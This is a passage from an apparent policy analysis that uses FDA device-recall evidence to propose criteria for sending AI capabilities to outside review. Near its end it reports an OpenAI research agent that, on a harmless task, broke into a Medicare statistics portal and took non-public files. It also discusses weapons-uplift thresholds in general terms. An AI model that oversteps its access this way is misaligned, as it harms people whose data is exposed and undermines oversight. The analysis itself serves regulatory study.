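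One would expect this pattern if better trials catch more faults. But it rests on 20 devices, and the researchers tested enough features that one could have stood out by chance. All 193 devices had satisfied the FDA, so the sample contained none whose evidence was poor enough to fail. The evidence could therefore still have been important, even though no other patterns appeared.

Timing may matter more than most features of the trials. Half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval, but the typical pivotal study followed patients for only six to nine months.

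Researchers disagree about how many recalls any review before sale could have prevented. Hall attributed 61 of the 118 class I recalls he studied to events after release, such as manufacturing mistakes, and concluded that more clinical testing would barely reduce the number. Mooghali and colleagues attributed only 10.6% of recalls to causes after release and 71.7% to causes before it. They studied different years and a broader set of recalls, but judgement probably also explains part of the difference. Hall decided each cause himself from public documents, and someone else might have blamed a fragile design for what he classed as a manufacturing mistake.

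In Hall's figures, causes that review might have caught accounted for 45% of the 510(k) recalls and 44% of the PMA recalls. The similar shares are only weak evidence that strict review is poor at removing such faults, because there were just 16 PMA recalls, and a sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

Some of these causes hardly apply to AI. Maisel found that manufacturing errors were the largest single cause of 510(k) recalls (28.8%), just ahead of design (28.4%). Copies of an AI model are identical, so there are no bad batches. Testing before release could therefore catch a larger share of a model's faults than of a device's, as long as the developer does not change the model afterwards.

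### Faults that nobody recalls

A recall happens only if someone finds a fault. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and the maker had identified the problem in 96% of them. The FDA has not ordered a recall since 1992. A maker that looks hard for faults will therefore have more recalls than one that does not.

The FDA can require makers of PMA devices to keep studying them after approval, and often does, but Zuckerman testified that it never made such studies a condition of 510(k) clearance. Among the devices that Mooghali and colleagues followed, 40.0% of those with a required study had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of those without. Either the studies uncovered faults or the FDA had ordered studies of the devices that worried it most, and the recall figures cannot show which.

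A fault can stay hidden for years when makers do not look for it or do not report it. GAO describes a blanket for patients with hypothermia that sometimes became hot enough to burn them. The maker had not reported the burns. An FDA inspector discovered them in 2023, and the recall began in December 2024. Underreporting also happens on a larger scale. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes new research that found at least 12,000 adverse events missing from the official count.

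Serious harm can also lead to a recall that isn't rated high-risk, or to no recall. The FDA rated the ASR hip recall class II, as Dubin and colleagues point out, so a count of high-risk recalls would leave out one of the most damaging device failures in recent decades. Zuckerman told the Senate that her own study had missed 158 recalls of hip, knee and ankle implants for this reason. Bayer withdrew Essure, an implant for permanent sterilisation, without a formal recall. Other recalls involve minor faults, such as GAO's example of a wrong expiry date on a package.

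A count of AI incidents would have the same bias. If outside reviewers examine only the most capable models, those models will probably have more serious faults and will certainly have more people looking for them. The reviewed models would then look worse than the rest, even if the reviewers did good work.

### Recalls that run in families

Two studies from January 2023 examine whether the choice of predicate is linked to later recalls. Both cover only devices cleared through 510(k), so they avoid comparing regulatory routes.

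*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with a class I recall of its own. This figure has the same weakness as Zuckerman's 71%, because it covers only devices that were recalled. The study therefore also compared devices descended from recalled predicates with a matched group, and found that the descendants were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall (confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

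This is strong evidence that when one device is dangerous, related devices are more likely to be dangerous too. It is weaker evidence that the FDA should have stopped the new devices. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the new device was cleared. In the other cases, the predicate's recall came too late to inform the FDA's decision. A predicate and its successor may also share a part, so a single defect can lead to recalls of both.

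*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) used software to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices, 11.4% of which later had a class I or class II recall. The chance of recall was 9.31 percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls, but only 0.8% of devices, or about 280, did so. Even if those predicates caused the whole increase, they would explain about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices.

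The same study found that devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls. An old predicate may belong to a stable type of product, with few new changes that could go wrong. The ASR hip doesn't contradict this, because its design was far from stable even though its ancestors dated from before 1976. Devices that cited more predicates had slightly more recalls. Maisel had also seen this pattern, and warned that a submission with many predicates often covers many products, each of which can fail.

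Eric Henry, who advises device companies at a law firm, objected in Schmitt's report for RAPS that a recall is often just a correction, after which the predicate is safe again. His point weakens the case for banning every recalled predicate, but it does not explain the sixfold difference, which concerns only the most serious recalls.

If a recalled predicate predicts problems with a new device, a regulator can send that device for closer review without knowing why, even if the link is not causal. Zhalechian and colleagues use recall data for prediction in this way. Claiming that closer review would prevent those problems requires stronger evidence.

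### AI-enabled devices

Nearly all medical devices that contain AI reached the market through the 510(k) route, so they offer almost no comparison between routes. Researchers have instead compared devices that had clinical testing with devices that did not.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

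The recalls also came early, 43.4% of them within a year of clearance. That figure overstates how early recalls come, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The share of all devices recalled in their first year is a fairer measure, and it was 3.4% for the AI-enabled devices, compared with 1.6% for the 510(k) devices from 2003 to 2009 in Maisel's analysis. AI-enabled devices seem to fail sooner, although the two groups are more than a decade apart.

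The validation result needs more caution because Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for how dangerous each device was or how many people used it. The number of users may matter a great deal. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices and had 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, but large companies also tend to sell more units, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used product.

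Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall. The raw rates look like strong support for testing:

- 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study had a recall (13 of 505).
- 7.8% of devices without a study had one (17 of 218).
- 7.2% of devices for which this information was missing had one (13 of 180).

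Most of the difference disappears once the model includes other features. For devices with missing information, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with no effect, a slight benefit or a large harm. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because they require an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1, which means a finding can have a one in five chance of being in the wrong direction.

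The estimate of 1.39 could also be too low. The statistical method is designed to pull uncertain estimates towards no effect. The model also controls for problems reported after each device went on sale. If poor testing leads to these problems and the problems lead to recalls, controlling for them hides part of the harm from poor testing. Ren and colleagues did not adjust for risk class, which could push the estimate either way.

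Their introduction also cites Dubin and colleagues' finding that most recalls involved 510(k) devices to suggest that less rigorous routes may produce more problems. Like Zuckerman's count fifteen years earlier, this leaves out how many devices reached the market by each route, so it can't show whether recall rates differ.

### What a better study would need

To isolate the effect of the review route, researchers would have to compare equally dangerous devices that went through different reviews. Some exist because the 1976 exception let class III devices through 510(k). The FDA cleared 228 this way between 2003 and 2007, and GAO found at least 67 more clearances of high-risk types between January 2009 and early 2011. Researchers could compare these with class III devices that went through PMA, although the FDA may have required PMA first for the types that worried it most. They could also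 follow one type of device before and after the FDA reclassified it.

The comparison would need an outcome other than recalls, ideally the rate of harm per patient, measured the same way for both groups. The Australian joint registry does this for hip implants. Few other devices have such a registry, and even the number of units in use is often unknown.

Better records of changes would help too. The FDA's database lists a 2012 class I recall of a heart pump because a part called a bend relief kept disconnecting. It also lists a 2010 supplement that changed the design of a bend relief on the same pump, but does not link the supplement to the recall. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* gives this as a reason why researchers cannot tell which changes cause recalls. Language models could do some of the tedious work of extracting data from device records.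 In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, a model that extracted facts from clearance documents agreed with human readers about 80% of the time on most items, while the humans agreed with each other 86% of the time. Automated extraction makes larger studies possible, but it does not reduce confounding.

Sample size may be the hardest problem. Suppose PMA halves the nine-year risk of a class I recall, from 11.6% to the 5.8% that Dubin and colleagues observed. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a study would need about 370 devices in each group. At 31 approvals a year, it would take 12 years to accumulate enough PMA devices, and another nine to follow the last of them. If PMA prevents only a quarter of these recalls, the study would need about 2,600 devices in each group, or about 85 years of approvals.

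Random assignment would remove the confounding. A regulator could send a random half of borderline products to strict review and the rest to light review, then track both groups in the same way. Review routes for AI models are not yet fixed, so a regulator could write this lottery into the rule from the start. Frontier models are even scarcer than PMA devices, so waiting for rare disasters would take far too long. A usable trial would have to count something more frequent, such as the serious faults that a single outside team, chosen and paid by the regulator, finds in both groups after release.

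## Choosing the criteria for outside review

Before a regulator can choose criteria, it has to decide what it is classifying. It could classify a whole model, a single capability such as finding flaws in software, or a product built on a model for a particular job. This decision is easier for the FDA because it can rely heavily on a device's intended use.

### Why intended use fails for a general-purpose model

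eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design or the way they distribute it can show that intent. Before a device goes on sale, though, the FDA typically relies on the maker's submission, especially the draft label, according to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017). Once the device is on the market, the agency can consider much wider evidence.

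Classifying by intended use works fairly well for a scalpel, which has few plausible uses. The developer of a general-purpose model could truthfully give its intended use as "answering questions and carrying out tasks", which covers nearly everything, harmless or dangerous. The mesh makers only needed a description broad enough to cover both hernia and prolapse. Regulators worry most about uses that no developer intends, such as cyberattacks. A developer could exclude cyberattacks from the intended use by banning them in its terms of use, but the model would still be just as good at them.

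Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would classify the actual use instead. Independent verification organizations are licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. They point out that the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluation. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues that FDA-style review fits finished applications best, because reviewers can check whether a product works for a known purpose. Nobody can list all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance, and the institute suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide there.

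But most of the products don't exist yet when a developer is about to release a model, and someone planning an attack will not submit the plan for review. Salvador (2024) therefore proposes in *Certified Safe* to regulate the model itself, if its developer plans to train it with more than a set amount of computation. Models are easy to count, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that other people can train a model further or build software around it, and that either can change its risk. Reports about many altered versions of a model may therefore provide little evidence, unlike reports from thousands of patients who took the same molecule.

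For decisions before release, the capability is the most useful unit to classify. It doesn't depend on what the developer intends, and testers can measure it before anyone has built a product. Like a device type, it also allows one classification to cover many products. A model has many capabilities, so the one in the strictest class should determine the model's review route, and the reviewer can concentrate on the capabilities that put the model in that class. Nobody can release a capability on its own, so the reviewer has to test it in the model as the developer will ship it, with its tools and safeguards. Review of dangers that depend on the setting, such as those in job screening, can wait until a company proposes that use.

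### Seven candidate criteria

| Criterion | Definition | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and irreversibility | The worst harm the capability could plausibly cause, and whether anyone could undo it | Is there a plausible route from this capability to death or other lasting harm, and for how many people? |
| Harm to people who never chose the product | Harm to people who neither use the product nor agreed to its use on them | Who would be hurt, and could they have refused? |
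| Novelty | The lack of an earlier model, already reviewed and widely used, with the same capability at a similar level | Which earlier model can do this as well, and how long have people used it? |
| Poorly understood failure | The lack of a reliable list of ways to fail, or of tests that detect them | Has anyone shown that the test results predict what happens in use? |
| Slow or hidden detection | A long gap between the first harm and the moment someone traces it to the model | If harm began on release day, who would notice, from what data and how soon? |
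| Autonomy | How much the system does between human checks | How many actions with serious effects could it take before a person could stop it? |
| The developer's interest | What the developer gains from a pass, and how much freedom it has in interpreting the test | Could the same results reasonably count as a fail, and what would a fail cost the company? |

The device record supports some of these criteria much better than others, and each can lead an assessor astray.

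### Severity and harm to bystanders

The severity of the harm a device could cause predicts recalls. Life-sustaining devices had more recalls than other devices in the studies by Maisel and by Mooghali and colleagues. For class I recalls, the link is partly circular, because the FDA rates a recall by how much harm the fault could do.

Irreversibility deserves as much weight as the risk of death. Neither the ASR hip nor transvaginal mesh keeps anyone alive, so an assessor who asked only about deaths might have let both through with little scrutiny, yet both were hard to remove once they had failed. In plastic surgery, implants have a higher recall rate than lasers, but this only suggests that irreversibility matters, since a recall is evidence of a fault and not of lasting harm.

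When judging severity, an imaginative assessor can find a route from almost any AI capability to catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest response just because someone can imagine a horrific outcome, and want regulators to also consider how people would respond to the danger. That is why the question includes the word "plausible". A severity threshold can also be too high. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill that Anthropic floated in Congress, under which the government could act only on an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model, so a system that wrongly cut off benefits to 100,000 people would not qualify.

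The case for counting harm to bystanders is economic. Salvador argues that developers and users get most of the benefits of frontier AI while the largest risks fall on the wider population. Neither the buyer nor the seller has enough reason to pay for safety. The AI Now Institute adds that the "user" of an AI system is often an employer or a public agency, which may have much more power than the people it uses the system on.

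Medical devices provide little evidence about how to weigh harm to bystanders, because device failures mostly hurt patients, who had usually agreed to treatment. But they do show that such agreement can be poorly informed. Women who accepted the early prolapse meshes had no clinical trial results to consider, because nobody had run any trials. An assessor who excused all harm to willing users would have excused the harm from those meshes. Potential harm to bystanders should therefore put a capability in a stricter class, but a capability should not get a lighter class just because it endangers only its users.

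### Novelty, poor understanding and slow detection

Novelty has a mixed record as a criterion for reviewing medical devices. The strict default for devices with no predicate kept the resurfacing version of the ASR hip off the US market, but also delayed harmless inventions for years.

Novelty can also be hard to see. The ASR XL combined features of older hip implants, the mesh came from hernia repair, and the JET 7 differed only a little from the version before it. An assessor who looks only for new parts will miss a new combination of old parts, or an old part used in a new place. Almost every frontier model, by contrast, is new in some respect, so a yes-or-no question about novelty would send nearly all of them to review. The assessor should instead compare how well each model performs at a particular capability.

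New products are often poorly understood, but an old type of product can be too, as metal-on-metal hips were. In all three device cases, the bench tests missed the fault that later hurt patients, and an outside reviewer running the same tests would have missed it too.

AI evaluators are less able than drug reviewers to estimate the probability of harm. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied for so long that drug reviewers know how to measure it and estimate its probability. For many AI harms, nobody can assign a probability, and there may be some harms that nobody has thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for instance, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Salvador notes that US spaceflight rules cap the expected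 number of casualties from certain launch hazards at 0.0001, but he does not think it reasonable to expect that precision for frontier AI.

This criterion can reward a developer for running few tests, because it will then find few puzzling results and may appear to understand its model well. The assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the tests work, and count a lack of evidence against the developer. Outside reviewers may not understand the model any better than its developer does. Kalkar and colleagues want them to be able to report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding it.

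The device cases strongly support slow detection as a criterion, since years passed before DePuy recalled its hip and before the FDA first warned about mesh. Regulators also lose leverage during such delays because, according to AI Now Institute, a regulator's power and a company's reasons to comply both peak before a product enters the market. Companies often fail to keep promises to study a product later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

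Unlike a maker of artificial hips, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access at once. This helps only after somebody notices the harm. The developer also loses this ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because other people then have copies.

Reviewers will not necessarily see harms that users cannot. A harm that takes five years to appear will probably escape a reviewer who has five weeks, unless some test can reveal it sooner. In such cases, a system for tracking outcomes, like the Australian joint registry, may be more useful than review. But detecting harm quickly after release is not enough if the first incident is catastrophic.

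### Autonomy and the developer's interest

Medical devices provide little evidence about the risks of autonomy. Perhaps the closest is Hall's finding that automatic external defibrillators and infusion pumps, which do part of their work without a doctor's constant attention, accounted for a large share of class I recalls. But without knowing how many of these devices were in use, nobody can tell whether autonomy made them more dangerous.

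Recent AI incidents are better evidence. Kalkar and colleagues refer to a series of breaches involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision. In some cases agents hacked into government data, and in others they leaked user information. However, a model's autonomy depends partly on who deploys it, since a customer can connect it to new tools after release. A person who approves every step may also be doing so without reading. Low autonomy doesn't make a capability safe either, because a model that can only answer questions may still give someone dangerous instructions.

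Medical device makers have sometimes withheld bad news, such as the burns from the hypothermia blanket. Salvador mentions a newspaper report that OpenAI pressured its safety team to rush through tests to meet a launch date.

Every company wants its product to pass, so a conflict of interest alone can't be the criterion for choosing which capabilities need outside review. But companies have more freedom in interpreting some results than others. Judging whether a model gives an attacker "meaningful" help leaves far more room for wishful thinking than a test with a fixed pass mark does.

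Outsiders can have an interest in the result too. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a reviewer whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient to win repeat business, citing the credit rating agencies that banks paid before 2008. Outside review therefore avoids this problem only if someone other than the developer chooses the reviewer and controls the payment. It also helps if the reviewer can refuse a release. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies have strong incentives to behave well in front of the FDA because their future profits depend on its later decisions. A reviewer who cannot refuse a release gives an AI developer no such incentive.

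### How the list compares with one written for lawmakers

Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which systems need independent evaluation by considering:

- how severe and how reversible the potential harm is
- whether the system uses sensitive data
- how autonomous it is
- how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are
- whether people can contest its important decisions
- how well existing oversight can assess it independently.

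They also list severity and autonomy, and their criterion about the people affected partly overlaps with harm to bystanders. They leave out novelty, poor understanding, slow detection and the developer's interest as grounds for sending a system to review, although they discuss conflicts of interest and weak test methods at length elsewhere.

Much of the difference between the two lists comes from what each one assesses. Sensitive data and the chance to contest a decision matter a great deal when a bank or an employer uses an AI product on someone, but a developer that has not yet released its model can say little about either. Novelty and poor understanding matter more before release, because nobody has experience of the model in use. Since the lists suit different stages, a job-screening product might need a review based on the other list even after its underlying model has passed one based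 on the seven criteria here.

Their question about existing oversight does belong in a review before release. They ask first whether a use needs evaluation, and then whether an independent organization has to do it. Sometimes a developer's internal tests or compliance with industry rules will be enough. In a survey they cite, respondents considered independent organizations useful mainly where harm is "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight falls short. An AI regulator that skipped the second question could repeat work that the FDA or an aviation authority already does.

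They also want lawmakers to set the criteria and the reviewers only to apply them. This is sensible, because a reviewer that could define its own remit might expand it to earn more fees or shrink it to please the companies it reviews.

### Combining the answers

Suppose an assessor scores a capability on seven criteria, each from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe concern). One rule sends the capability to outside review if its scores total at least 10 out of 21. Another sends it if at least one score is 3. The two rules can give opposite answers. For example, a capability that scores 3 on one criterion and 0 on the other six would go to review only under the second rule.

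| Criterion | Booking and paying for travel | Writing control software for a dam's floodgates |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and irreversibility | 1 | 3 |
| Harm to people who never chose the product | 0 | 3 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |
| Poorly understood failure | 2 | 1 |
| Slow or hidden detection | 1 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0 |
| The developer's interest | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Outside review if the total is at least 10? | Yes | No |
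| Outside review if any score is 3? | No | Yes |

Adding up the scores sends the travel agent to review and lets the floodgate software through, even though a mistake with the floodgates could drown people downstream. In a sum, a good answer on one criterion can cancel a terrible answer on another. Adding also counts some worries twice, since novel capabilities are often poorly understood. The result also depends on numbers that nobody can defend very precisely. If the assessor gave the travel agent 1 for novelty instead of 2, it would no longer need review.

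Requiring review after a single severe score avoids the cancelling, but it can send far too many capabilities to review. If a capability had a one in ten chance of a severe score on each of the seven criteria, and the scores were independent, about 52% of capabilities would need review (1 − 0.9^7). The share might be higher for frontier models, because many of their capabilities would score 3 for novelty alone. The rule also lets a harm that one assessor imagines trigger a review, which is the problem Carpenter and Ezell identify with worst-case scenarios.

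Under US device law, a device belongs in class III only if it is both poorly understood and high-stakes, and a dangerous but familiar device usually gets a lighter outside review. This suggests using the criteria for two separate decisions about AI capabilities. Severity, including harm to bystanders, would determine whether a capability needs an outside reviewer. Novelty, poor understanding and slow detection would determine how thorough the review has to be. Autonomy and the developer's interest could settle close calls.

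The floodgate software would then get a light outside review against established engineering standards, perhaps from the authority that already inspects the dam. Only the developer's own testers would review the travel agent. If nobody could say how severe a capability's harm might be, it would be treated as severe until an outsider decided otherwise, much as a device without a predicate starts in class III.

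### The dispute over approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a full review of this kind, in which the regulator can refuse release. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. PMA and new drug approval both work this way.

Salvador thinks requiring a regulator's approval would suit frontier AI, and bases his design mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Developers all build their models in similar stages, so a regulator could add checkpoints without disrupting their work. Few models are capable enough to cause disaster, so a regulator could examine each one closely. Developers would also have to share safety information that they now keep to themselves, and the regulator could recall a model if dangerous behaviour appeared later.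 Salvador would require approval before training as well as before release, because a thief could steal an unreleased model.

The AI Now Institute is more cautious. It favours reviewing applications before release but takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. One of its better arguments is that drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until a regulator demanded evidence. It also wants reviewers to check that an AI product does what its maker promises, because nobody can weigh risks against benefits without evidence of the benefits.

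Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the necessary conditions exist yet. Drug approval works because regulators can identify the product and the company, watch the tests, and measure harms that are common enough for statistical analysis. Enforcing such rules also takes many people. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody oversees AI developers on a similar scale. Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that these obstacles don't prove approval rules for AI are impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block most drugs before sale, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI regulators could likewise learn from lighter rules first, though Carpenter and Ezell concede that the most severe harms might occur before regulators have learned enough.

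The two sides agree more than they seem to. Salvador himself calls it a "deep challenge" to list requirements that would together show a model to be safe, and another to prove that a model meets them. The sides disagree mostly about whether a regulator should have a veto before it has good tests. The FDA's refusal to approve the resurfacing hip suggests that a veto can be useful even then. DePuy had to prove the hip safe and could not, so the agency did not have to prove it dangerous. A regulator that applied this standard to every AI capability might approve almost nothing, so the standard makes sense only where the potential harm is severe.

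Critics also object that outside review delays useful products. AI Now Institute quotes Thierer and Chilson, two opponents of AI licensing, who call it a recipe for "technological stagnation". Salvador takes the objection seriously, because clinical trials can last a decade and he thinks no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year. He replies that a regulator with few models to review could start planning its tests while the developer was still designing the model. He adds that some of the delay is intended, because it goes into safety tests that the developer would otherwise skip. Starting early would no longer prevent delays if the regulator had many models to review.

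Leaving review until after release can also be disruptive. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States, and Anthropic shut the models down because it could not enforce that restriction. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

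The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval because it expects political favouritism and capture by industry. Yet it considers the White House's informal process "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", because nobody outside knows why the models were judged too dangerous or, later, safe enough to return. A formal process would at least involve published reasons and a right of appeal. The shutdown also disrupted businesses that already relied on the models, whereas a delay before release would mainly have kept them waiting for something new. If developers knew the criteria in advance, they could identify the capabilities likely to delay a release and start testing those early.

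## The criteria applied to four AI capabilities

In 2026 developers or governments had to make decisions about four very different capabilities: help with biological or chemical weapons, autonomous action on computer networks, automation of AI research, and the prescribing of acne treatments. An assessor can score each one from 0 to 3 on the seven criteria, but needs cut-offs to turn the scores into a route. These are reasonable ones:

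- If severity or harm to bystanders scores 3, the capability goes to an outside reviewer. If neither scores above 1, the developer tests it alone. Anything in between is a close call, and a 3 for autonomy or the developer's interest tips it towards outside review.
- Once a capability goes to an outside reviewer, a 3 for novelty, poor understanding or slow detection means a full review. Otherwise the reviewer only compares the model with one already reviewed, or with an established standard.

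The scores below are judgements. Another assessor could set many of them a point higher or lower, but only some of those changes would alter the route.

### Help with biological or chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for this capability. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

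Anthropic publishes its judgements in system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of a new model. It put Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 in September 2026, and in November it judged that its stronger model, Mythos 5.2, was still below CB-2. Anthropic has become less sure when judging that a model is below CB-2. For Mythos 5, it called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it held the same view "with some uncertainty". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

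Anthropic also writes the thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now covers only models that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that could significantly help well-resourced attackers might already have met the old threshold.

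The best public experiment concerns the lower threshold. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, and the difference was not significant.

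That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. The AI group also got further through almost every stage. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

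The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are much less capable than Mythos 5.2. It provides very little evidence about CB-2, because the participants were novices and CB-2 is about replacing experts. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of their funders. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

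| Criterion | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and irreversibility | A pathogen could kill many people, and nobody could call it back | 3 |
| Harm to people who never chose the product | Nearly all the victims would be bystanders | 3 |
| Novelty | Several models are already at CB-1, but help with novel weapons would be new | 2 |
| Poorly understood failure | Models do well on written biology tests, but this did not carry over clearly to the laboratory | 3 |
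| Slow or hidden detection | Attackers work in secret, and nobody might ever trace an outbreak to a model | 3 |
| Autonomy | A person still has to do the laboratory work | 1 |
| The developer's interest | "Functionally replace" leaves a lot of room for interpretation | 3 |

These scores lead to a full outside review. Anthropic already concedes that its models are at CB-1, so at that threshold the reviewer should mostly try to break the safeguards. Near CB-2, the reviewer has to judge the ability itself, which takes longer. MCNAIR, an outside group that examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out how much Anthropic's case depends on tests that need human participants or experts.

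The trial doesn't justify a lower severity score. Almost nobody finished the tasks with or without AI, but the trial was too small and its models too old to show that there is no plausible route from the model to a weapon. Anthropic's own statement about Mythos 5 is also evidence against that conclusion. Even if severity and harm to bystanders both scored 2, the capability would still need independent review because of the developer's interest.

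A trial that found no help from current models could change the route, but it would have to be much larger, with about 320 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Researchers would also have to recruit trained biologists to learn anything about CB-2.

### Acting autonomously on computer networks

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal.

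The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. But Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was worse. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

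Anthropic, like OpenAI, has models that can do this. In tests of skills such as developing ways to exploit software flaws, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

| Criterion | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and irreversibility | This breach did little damage, but a similar one at a hospital could kill someone | 3 |
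| Harm to people who never chose the product | Australians whose data the government holds had no say in what OpenAI's agent did | 3 |
| Novelty | Earlier models could also attack computer systems, but less well | 2 |
| Poorly understood failure | A harmless request led to a break-in, which a test with malicious requests would not predict | 3 |
| Slow or hidden detection | OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach, even though it had the records | 2 |
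| Autonomy | An agent can take many steps before a person checks its work | 3 |
| The developer's interest | A break-in is fairly easy to recognise, but the developer decides when to look and whom to tell | 2 |

This capability also needs a full outside review, and the timing matters as much as the depth. The agent that breached the portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a rule that applied only before release would not have covered it. An outsider would have to examine such a model before the developer connects it to the open internet, even for the developer's own research. Similarly, a company needs the FDA's permission to test a risky unapproved device on patients.

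The review route could become lighter if the developer narrowed what the agent can do. An agent that can reach only a fixed list of websites is much less dangerous, as long as an outsider has tried to get it past that list and failed. Live monitoring would also help because it could cut detection time from weeks to minutes.

Assessors would again dispute the severity score. Someone who counts only the harm that occurred might give 1 for both severity and harm to bystanders, which would leave the capability with OpenAI's own testers. Someone who considers what the agent could have reached would give severity a 3. The second reading fits the criterion better, since severity is scored on the worst plausible harm, and an agent that breaks into a statistics portal while researching medical spending has not shown that it would stop at a more important system. The lower score has some support, however,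 because critical systems may have better defences, and an agent that can enter a statistics portal may not be able to enter them.

### Automating AI research

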